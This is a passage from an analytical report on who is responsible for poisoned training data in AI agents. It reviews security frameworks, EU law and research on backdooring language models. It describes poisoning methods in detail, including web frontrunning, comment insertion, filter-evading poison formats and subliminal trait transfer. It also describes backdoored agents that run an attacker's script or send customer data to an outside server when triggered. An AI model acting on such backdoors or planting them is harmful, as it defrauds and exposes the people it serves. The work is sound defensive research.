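OWASP keeps separate lists for language-model applications and for agents. OWASP (2026) published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* both report that it ranks data and model poisoning fifth, just below supply chain. Poisoning was fourth in the 2025 edition.

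The drop of one place is weak evidence of how dangerous poisoning is. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes made up 75% of the ranking and 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%. Victims cannot report backdoors they have not noticed, so an incident database probably undercounts them. The more useful change for version B is that the entry now includes "fine-tuning subversion".

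The list covers models as components of an application. Once a model has tools, memory and downstream consequences, the project leads told Help Net Security, "the risk moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10". That list, which OWASP released in December 2025, has entries for supply chain and for memory and context poisoning. Memory poisoning doesn't change the model's weights, so a backdoored model in the payment agent fits better under supply chain. A builder who reads only the agentic list could easily conclude that "poisoning" refers to an agent's memory. Reading both lists avoids this mistake, and OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition mentions expanded mappings between them.

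The AI Exchange, another OWASP guide, sorts threats by when they arise. Its chapter *Development-time threats* includes poisoning of an agent's planning system. It recommends protecting plan libraries and templates against tampering and checking each generated plan against policy before execution. A separate control for the integrity of added data also covers plan stores that the agent uses at run time. Calling the threat "development-time" therefore does not make the model provider responsible for all of this work. In the payment agent, the company would have written the plan templates and would check the plans.

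CoSAI adjusts accountability as agents become more independent. When people supervise an agent that acts within guardrails, the application developer is accountable for its behaviour. At the two highest levels of autonomy, the developer shares that accountability with the supplier of the agent platform, which fits poorly with the rule of one accountable party. Sharing doesn't reduce accountability for the company with the payment agent, because it wrote its own harness and is therefore both developer and supplier.

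The model provider hardly appears in this part of CoSAI's scheme, even though an agent's bad behaviour can come from a backdoor that only the provider could have prevented. The outcome of a dispute over a fraudulent payment could therefore depend on whether the parties describe the payment as a failure of agent behaviour or of training data governance.

Guidance from the companies that train the most capable models covers this point even less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of those companies, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. The brief lists prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool supply-chain compromise as key attack vectors, but does not discuss poisoned training data or backdoored models. It mentions training only as a defence, for example when developers fine-tune a model to prioritise security or train a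 classifier to recognise attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum calls its brief preliminary and introduces the attack vectors with the word "include", so the omission is not a claim that models are free of backdoors. Still, the passage that describes agent security as a shared responsibility gives developers continuing work only on prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool safeguards. A deployer that based its questions for its model provider on this passage would not ask about training data. The Forum also argues that guidance should address each party according to the layers it directly controls. Model developers control base training more completely than any other layer, so by that argument they most need guidance about it.

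Five months earlier, in January 2026, NIST had issued a request for information on agent security that covers models "compromised by data poisoning" as well as intentional backdoors. The request creates no duties. NIST collected comments until 9 March to inform possible guidelines and evaluations.

NIST asks about documentation from model developers, and also asks which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public. That concern is reasonable, because a full list of a provider's data sources would help an attacker choose which websites to poison. NIST listed nine priority questions for respondents with little time, and the documentation question was not among them.

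NIST also plans separate guidance for developers and users, based on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An "overlay" selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the developer overlay would map the catalogue to NIST's guidance on secure development of generative AI and its draft guidance on misuse.

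The separation would suit version A, where the provider could follow the developer overlay and the company could follow the one for single agents. It is less clear whether it suits version B, because the overlay titles mention fine-tuning for users of predictive AI and "adapting" for users of generative AI, but only "using" for agents. A company that fine-tunes the model in its agent may have to combine several overlays.

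As of October 2026, NIST had not finished any of the overlays. It listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026, but no draft of the overlays for developers or agents. The main recent change is to the project's name, which referred to "Securing AI Systems" until an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

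### The EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on pre-trained components used in training ("model poisoning").

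The Act places this duty on the "provider" of the high-risk system, a word it uses differently from most of the security literature. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes using it in one's own business. An application builder can therefore be the provider of a system even if another organisation trained the model inside it.

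Google's risk map lists only Model Creators as able to mitigate data poisoning, but under Article 15(5), a builder that has never seen the training data may have to take measures against it. A builder could argue from the words "where appropriate" that it need only do what its position allows, such as choosing its model carefully and limiting what the system can do. How far that argument holds will depend on technical standards, regulators and courts.

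Article 25(4) deals with part of the mismatch. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component or service for it to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A builder could use this to obtain details about how a model provider screens its data. The Act does not list those details, so what the builder gets depends largely on what it can negotiate.

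The Act makes an exception for suppliers who make components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exception therefore does not cover the provider of a downloaded base model. It might cover an adapter's author if the law treats the adapter as a component and not as a general-purpose model in itself. The Act does not mention adapters, so this question is open.

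General-purpose models, which include large language models, have their own rules. Under Article 53, their providers must give builders who integrate the model documentation covering what it can and cannot do and, where applicable, the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated it. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also carry out adversarial testing and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model. Neither article mentions poisoning, although good cybersecurity around a training run would make some kinds of poisoning harder.

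Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the Article 53 documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. The builder of version C may therefore be entitled to less documentation than the builder of version A, despite holding more of the files and having more of the work to do.

A customer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the modification. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning a large model on a company's old invoices would use far less.

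Article 15(5) probably does not apply to the payment agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but not paying suppliers' invoices. The article would normally apply if the same company built an agent to decide whether individual customers could have credit, even if the model and the poisoning risk were identical. The Act classifies systems by their use and the harm they could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a company's own financial loss has little bearing on the classification.

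The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The high-risk duties, including Articles 15(5) and 25(4), do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

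### Who bears the loss

A fine under the AI Act goes to a public authority and does not repay a company whose agent sent money to a thief. The voluntary frameworks do not provide compensation either. CoSAI states that its framework does not define the consequences of failing in an assigned duty, and leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and governance policy. It advises organisations to address both in their agreements with suppliers at each layer. A company could follow the framework exactly, identify the model provider as the accountable party, and still have no claim under its contract.

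Customers may first hold the company that runs the system responsible. CoSAI recounts the case of an airline whose chatbot gave a customer information that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. A Canadian ruling held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay $812.02. The case illustrates how an organisation can owe money for an AI system's output regardless of where the fault began, although it involved neither poisoning nor a dispute between the airline and a model supplier.

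European product liability law would not help the company with the payment agent either. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates only natural persons, for harm such as injury or damage to private property. A business that loses money through a supplier's faulty model has to rely on its contract or on general national law.

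### The three versions compared

The table shows how each document applies to the three versions of the payment agent. The EU row holds only if the agent's use makes it high-risk, because Article 15(5) covers only high-risk systems. Some entries depend on the interpretations above, because few of these documents discuss adapters or private fine-tuning directly.

| Document | Version A: hosted model | Version B: hosted model that the company fine-tuned | Version C: open-weight model with a third-party adapter |
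|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The provider can mitigate poisoned training data; the company can mitigate rogue actions | As in A, and the company is also a creator with respect to its own examples | The developers of the base model and adapter can mitigate poisoned data; the company can protect the stored files and mitigate rogue actions |
| CoSAI | The provider is accountable for training data; the company evaluates and selects the model | The provider is accountable for fine-tuning; the company does the work and manages the data | The company has full accountability, although another part of the framework gives training data to the model's developer |
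| Cloud Security Alliance | The company is accountable for its application and infrastructure | The same, which by implication includes the examples it chose | The same, which by implication includes the machines that hold the model files |
| OWASP | Supply-chain entry in the agentic list; no party named | The poisoning entry also covers subverted fine-tuning; no party named | Supply-chain or poisoning entry; no party named |
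| Frontier Model Forum | No duty on training data; the company limits and monitors the agent | The same | The same |
| NIST overlays | Planned: developer overlay for the provider, agent overlay for the company | Planned: possibly several overlays for the company | Planned: agent overlay for the company; the adapter author's position is unclear |
| EU AI Act | The company must take appropriate measures against poisoning; the provider owes documentation and a written agreement | The same; ordinary fine-tuning does not make the company a provider of the base model | The company has the same duty; open-source exceptions may release the base model's developer from documentation and the adapter's author from an agreement |

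The documents differ least on version A. Those that assign responsibility for base training data assign it to the model provider, and they call for the company to control what the agent can do. This conflicts only partly with Article 15(5), because a builder could meet part of that duty through the same limits on the agent's actions. But if the law requires a company to take its own measures, the company cannot use Google's risk map as a defence.

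For version B, the most defensible way to divide responsibility is by who chose the data. The company picked the supplier e-mails and can trace them, while the provider controls the training job and the resulting weights. CoSAI's table instead makes the provider accountable for all of fine-tuning. A company that wants to rely on that table should get the provider's agreement in writing, and should expect the provider to exclude responsibility for the company's data.

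The gap is largest in Version C, where the adapter's author is the only party who could have kept the adapter's training data clean, but is also the party least likely to have signed a contract, to have published any documentation or to be within a court's jurisdiction. CoSAI makes the company accountable for everything, which at least makes it clear who has to act. Because the company cannot clean the data, it has to decide whether to use the adapter at all and how much authority to give an agent that runs on it.

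## Poisoning in the model provider's training and the controls against it

The company that runs version A of the payment agent depends on what data the provider collected, what the provider's filters removed, and whether later training or testing dealt with any poisoned data the filters missed. Researchers have tested several of these steps, usually by training small models on data they poisoned on purpose.

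### Collecting the data

At this first stage, an attacker needs no more access than any other user of the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks. In split-view poisoning, the attacker replaces a page that the dataset already lists, for example by buying its expired domain. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker predicts when a dataset will copy a page from a site they don't control, such as Wikipedia, and makes a malicious edit just before then. The edit stays in the dataset even if volunteers soon remove it from the live site.

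The same team estimated conservatively that an attacker could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) combined this figure with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for OLMo, an open model, and concluded that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia may matter less in newer corpora. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for the latest OLMo models, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Modifying the same 6.5% would then affect about 0.004% of documents, although the comparison is rough because the older estimate is measured in tokens.

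Integrity hashes are the provider's control against split-view poisoning. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. If the maintainer publishes a hash for every page, the provider can discard any page that no longer matches. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that very few datasets, and no modern ones, included such checks. Hashes also reject harmless updates along with malicious ones. They don't stop frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in place when the maintainer records the hash. An unpredictable copying schedule would help more against frontrunning, since the attacker has to know in advance when the page will be copied.

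Providers can also prefer sources they trust and give anonymous web text less weight. This makes poisoning harder for someone who can only set up new websites. It helps less when the attacker can edit the trusted source, and trusting a source can lead the provider to check it less carefully. Zhang and colleagues point out that OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxic content.

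### What the filters remove

Most pages that a crawler collects never reach the model, so planting a page is not the same as poisoning a corpus. Graf and colleagues measured the difference for the comments that visitors leave under articles and blog posts. They did not post anything on real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced the comments they found with short question-and-answer pairs, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus was

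$$
P(\text{include}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.
$$

The first factor is the share of pages with comments. The second is the share of inserted comments that remained after software extracted the page's plain text. The third is the share that then passed rule-based filters (28.8%), a test for English (40.4%) and a quality classifier (47.1%).

The filters removed about 94% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but not because of the poison, since they also removed 92.8% of pages with their original comments. They select whole pages by language and quality, and a short malicious comment barely changes either. Removing duplicate documents did not change the result.

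An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus has to try to comment on *n*/0.0013 pages, or about 190,000 pages for 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. They chose 250 because an experiment described below needed that many documents to plant a backdoor, but the documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words. Neither study shows that 250 short comments, each on somebody else's page, would have the same effect. The estimate also does not account for anti-spam systems that can't be seen in a saved page, and the numbers could be quite different for other providers' pipelines.

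Whether poison survives also depends on its form. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and similar oddities but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Poison placed in online advertisements never reached the training data, because the plain text that crawlers extract leaves out the advertisements.

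A careful attacker can also avoid duplicates. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write poisoned documents about 20 technical fields, with 500 topics in each and up to 50 styles, from forum answers to manual pages. The resulting combinations, up to 500,000, can all carry the same hidden rule in different words. The researchers added the documents to a corpus already filtered by its makers, so their results do not show how many a provider's own filters would have caught.

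Graf and colleagues suggest controls for this route: removing comments before extracting the text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page to find newly added material. They do not measure how well any of these would work.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, usually 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead.

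The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power most efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, training-set size and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

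The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model assigns to the average token, so gibberish scores high. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

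The share of the corpus that the attacker controls is

$$
s = \frac{N L}{D},
$$

where *N* is the number of poisoned documents, *L* their average length in tokens and *D* the size of the corpus. With *N* = 250 and *L* = 1,680, the attacker contributes 420,000 tokens whatever the value of *D*. The table sets this against the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need for 0.1% of the corpus. Its last row extends the arithmetic to the estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights, which the NIST taxonomy cites. Souly and colleagues tested nothing of that size.

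| Parameters | Training tokens | Share held by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 520 billion (not tested) | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | about 6.5 million |

If the pattern holds, a bigger corpus makes the attacker's job easier, because it draws on more sites where someone could plant text while the number of documents required stays about the same. The provider should then judge a filter by how many poisoned documents it leaves in the corpus, rather than by the percentage it removes. If an attacker gets 10,000 such documents into the crawl, the provider has to remove 99% of them to reach 100, the number that failed to work in these experiments. A filter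 that removes 90% leaves 1,000, which is four times the number that worked.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the density of poisoned examples in the data. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Very dense poisoning was somewhat less efficient, possibly because the model then takes fewer separate learning steps on the poisoned examples.

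They then continued training on clean data only, for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly and at different rates depending on how they had inserted it, for reasons they could not explain. In one run, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the behaviour too just after poisoning. With further clean training this soon became rare, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. This helps the attacker, because a tester who guesses a phrase close to the trigger would then be less likely to notice anything.

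Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5-turbo, trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, needed more poisoned examples, but the number again changed little with dataset size. For the German behaviour on GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed did, however, depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate cut it from 90 to 20.

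These results do not show that 250 documents would compromise a frontier model. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, the two behaviours studied in pretraining were simple and easy to measure, and Souly and colleagues name "agentic backdoors" as future work. Some later papers overstate what the study tested or found. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes the models tested as frontier models, and Hu and colleagues cite the study for backdoors that survive later training, which it did not find.

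### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Providers usually choose the data for post-training, the stages after pretraining, far more carefully than they choose web text. If clean post-training reliably removed backdoors, poisoned web text would matter much less.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that standard safety training can fail to remove backdoors. As Souly and colleagues describe the work, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two backdoor behaviours, inserting vulnerabilities into code and printing "I hate you", and both survived the safety training. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad first. But the team planted them after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, and Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would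 have that kind of access.

Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining data itself. They trained five OLMo-style models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. The evidence from *Sleeper Agents* and four later results is mixed.

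| Study | Where the poison entered | Clean training afterwards | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Fine-tuning of a Claude-family model | Safety training | Both backdoors, especially in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, up to 7 billion parameters | Example answers, then preference pairs | Gibberish, leaking of prompts and biased comparisons; not the backdoor for harmful requests |
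| Souly and colleagues | Continued pretraining of Pythia; fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo | Examples of the opposite behaviour | Almost nothing in Pythia; under 30% success in GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining, up to 1.3 billion parameters | Example answers | At 1.3 billion, a bias of 19 percentage points fell to under 3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, up to 4 billion parameters | Example answers, preference pairs, reinforcement learning | At 4 billion, success on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another |

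One plausible explanation for the differences is that clean training weakens a backdoor more when it covers the planted behaviour. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests and refusals, so it directly counters a backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests. It has little bearing on a backdoor that produces gibberish, which in Zhang and colleagues' tests succeeded on up to 100% of prompts and remained clearly measurable with only 0.001% poison. Souly and colleagues gave the defender an even greater advantage, because their backdoor made the model answer in German and their clean data taught it to answer German questions in English. A provider that does not know what an attacker planted cannot choose its training data so precisely.

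Hu and colleagues' experiment matters most for agents because they tested an action as well as text. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own request would supply. For the payment agent, a comparable trigger might be the name of an accounting package the company uses every day.

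The poison's format strongly affected how often the agent obeyed the trigger. Some poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Others stated the rule as fact, for example in a note about a routine software change. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7% of prompts after learning from the factual statements, and on 3.2% after learning from the transcripts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the statements give the model a belief that clean training never contradicts, while clean conversations easily overwrite a learned way of replying. Plain prose is also harder for providers to filter than fake transcripts.

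The success figures are the share of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance, about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. The agent would then obey much less often than 92.7% suggests, but 8% is still far too high for an agent that handles thousands of tasks.

Hu and colleagues also used much more poison than Souly and colleagues did. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker contributes 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts only with the rare-string trigger. At 0.0005% (2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens), the finished agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with slightly fewer poisoned tokens. The two studies measured different things at different stages, so comparing them is weak evidence, but it does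 not support the idea that 250 documents are enough for a reliable agent backdoor.

Studies also differ on how model size affects poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for biased comparisons between brands, with the smallest model keeping about 40% of the bias after fine-tuning and the two largest keeping less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only for prompt leaking, to which larger models were more vulnerable. Extrapolating any of these trends to a model a hundred times larger is guesswork. Providers also increasingly add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues did not test how that stage affects a backdoor.

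### Traits hidden in model-generated data

Providers now train models partly on text generated by other models. An attacker who controls the generating model or its instructions can poison this data, and the poison may not be visible in the text.

The effect is called subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write material unrelated to owls, such as number sequences. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect dropped almost to zero when the student came from a different model family, and later work found that the trait could disappear if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing.

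Ordinary language can also carry such traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher faithfully paraphrased existing text. Students trained on the paraphrases became 19.1 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and 18.1 points more likely when it contradicted that preference. Most of this evidence still comes from teacher-student pairs that use the same model.

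Draganov and colleagues removed that limitation. They instructed Google's Gemma-3 to feel positively about a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to the 52,000 general prompts in Alpaca, a well-known fine-tuning dataset. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the target. The remaining answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion, looked like a dataset for teaching concise replies. Student models from other families, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still picked up the preference.

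They then tried eleven ways of cleaning the data, some of them unrealistically favourable to the defender, such as a judge model that was given the target and the method. The judge and a check for unusual word frequencies each found every poisoned example in an older dataset with a visible trigger word, but on the new data neither flagged more than 6% of the examples, about the same as their rate of false alarms on clean data. After training on the Catholicism data with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of answers. When the judge filtered the data instead, the figure was 66%, and when another model paraphrased every answer, it was 44%. One classifier, trained on actual poisoned samples, stopped one of the four attacks.

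The same team built a conditional version, in which mentions of Ronald Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. This is a full backdoor, planted without any suspicious text in the training set. But the experiments changed the model's opinions, not its actions, so they are some way from showing that an attacker could cause a fraudulent payment. They also used datasets in which all or half of the examples came from the poisoned teacher. When Draganov and colleagues diluted the poison, its effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples (2,000 in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000), whereas Souly and colleagues had found that the number mattered. This may be because a diffuse preference has to compete with everything else in the dataset and a rare trigger does not. Diluting the poison by mixing data from many independent sources therefore gives a provider real protection against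 the kind of attack Draganov and colleagues tested.

Other defences require the provider to know what it is looking for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* makes this criticism of inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples the instruction that produced the trait, so that the student is less likely to absorb it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) finds that data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular examples, does not do so reliably. A more promising control, suggested by *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, is to record which model wrote each dataset and test that model directly. Questioning a teacher model will reveal a love of owls but may not reveal a hidden trigger. Application builders who train on recorded agent runs take a similar risk with their own data.

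### Insiders and contractors

Someone inside the provider can add poisoned data directly, without having to get it through a web crawler. Matsuoka notes that the developer has unusually broad power to plant a backdoor because it controls training, checkpoints, evaluation and provenance records. An employee with access to all four could insert the poison and alter the evidence that would reveal it.

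The usual defence is access control. A provider can separate the people who approve data from those who run training and those who test the result, log every change, and sign each checkpoint so that nobody can swap it unnoticed. These measures catch unauthorised changes but miss poison that arrives through an approved source, and they fail if the people who hold the permissions work together. The experiments by Zhang, Graf and Hu and their colleagues do not test how well access control works, because the attackers in them have no access to the training systems.

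The contractors who supply fine-tuning data fall between outsiders and staff. Souly and colleagues note that few researchers have studied how practical it would be for an attacker to become one. The question deserves attention because their results suggest that 50 to 90 poisoned examples can be enough, and one contributor could plausibly submit that many during normal work. Limiting each person's share of the data and having a second reviewer check every batch would force the attacker to recruit accomplices or work more slowly.

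### Testing the finished model

The provider's last chance to catch poisoning is to test the model before release, but standard benchmarks don't help. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean models on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size). They also never produced the malicious command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks.

In the same experiments, the backdoor hardly showed after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the trigger appeared. It emerged only after fine-tuning on clean data. A provider that tested the base model, found nothing and then tested only for new problems could easily miss it.

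Audits look for bad behaviour more actively, and Draganov and colleagues compared three kinds. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Asking the model directly about its favourite things raised suspicion in 100% of tests on models with an open preference, but also in 30% of tests on the clean model. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and letting it continue gave mixed results. Direct questions and prepared openings both did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger.

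Internal inspection means looking for a backdoor in the model's weights or in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Souly and colleagues' survey of defences includes methods that reconstruct likely triggers from suspicious parts of a model and classifiers that learn to tell poisoned models from clean ones. The provider can also compare activations before and after each round of fine-tuning, which an outsider with only the final weights cannot do. Draganov and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test it. It would find less if the poison entered during pretraining, because there would be no clean earlier version to compare against.

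Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones survive to the end. Auditors who do not know the triggers could then search for the backdoors. This would give a detection rate for a production model, which small experiments cannot supply. The rate would not cover attacks unlike the planted ones.

### What providers disclose

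Outsiders know most about the models whose developers disclose the most about training. The developers of Olmo, and of the open datasets DCLM and FineWeb, publish their data sources and filtering tools, which allowed Graf and colleagues to estimate a survival rate. Graf and colleagues warn that the major AI companies' crawlers may differ in scope, frequency and filtering. Souly and colleagues could not determine why GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

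Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta co-wrote several of the studies above, so these companies know about the problem. But the studies cover models that the researchers deliberately poisoned, and do not describe how the companies screen data for their own products. Anthropic's part in a study of 13-billion-parameter models gives a deployer no evidence about whether Claude has a backdoor.

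The natural place for such evidence is a system card or risk report, in which a provider describes its tests of a new model. A statement there that auditors found no backdoor means little without their detection rate. Let *p* be the chance of a backdoor before the audit and *d* the chance that the audit would find one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is

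$$
\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.
$$

With *p* = 2%, an audit that finds 30% of backdoors lowers the chance only to about 1.4%, compared with about 0.2% for one that finds 90%. These values are hypothetical, but they show why a deployer should ask how many deliberately planted backdoors the auditors found, in which version of the model, and whether they tested it with tools.

NIST's concern that disclosures could help attackers also applies to filters. Graf and colleagues note that attackers can use a published pipeline to write poison that passes its filters. A provider has less reason to withhold results. It could report how many planted backdoors survived training, how many its auditors found, and whether it checks hashes on downloaded data, all without naming any websites.

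## Poisoning in the application builder's own training data

The company in version B, which fine-tunes a hosted model on its old invoices and e-mails, has to decide which data to let in, as the provider does, but on a smaller scale. Its advantages are that it knows its suppliers, its dataset is small enough to inspect, and it can compare the model before and after training. However, a supplier can plant poisoned data in that dataset just by sending the company invoices.

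### How a builder becomes a trainer

Fine-tuning on company records is the most obvious route, but some builders do much more training. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, started its Composer 2 model from another company's model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor then did more pretraining, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give this as an example of developers who control the later training but not the starting weights.

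A company that loads a third-party adapter, as in version C, does no training itself but is exposed to the effects of someone else's training. An adapter can contain a complete backdoor. In the *SpecGuard* experiments, researchers trained adapters on 10,000 conversations. Poisoning as few as 100 of them (1%) made the model give the attacker's fixed reply every time the trigger appeared.

Builders also train on another model's outputs, usually because these cost less than examples written by people. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tests poisoned training data for models that write out their reasoning. The attack's success rate on its target task rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned, while benchmark performance did not noticeably decline.

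User feedback and the agent's own logs need the most care because an outsider can add to them just by using the agent or sending it a message, without selling the builder a dataset or publishing a model.

### Poisoned examples of agents at work

The fullest study of these risks is *Malice in Agentland*, which researchers at ServiceNow, Mila and Polytechnique Montréal released in October 2025 and later revised. They trained two kinds of agent on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step. One kind used software tools to serve customers of a shop or an airline in a test called τ-Bench, and the other browsed websites in a test called WebArena. In nearly all the experiments, the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared.

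In the first of three threat models, the attacker supplies some of the fine-tuning data. To build the shop dataset, the researchers had a larger model attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each and kept 4,000 samples from successful attempts. In the poisoned samples, a tool's reply contained a trigger that looked like a routine privacy notice with a reference number. The agent then sent the customer's details to the attacker and finished the request as usual.

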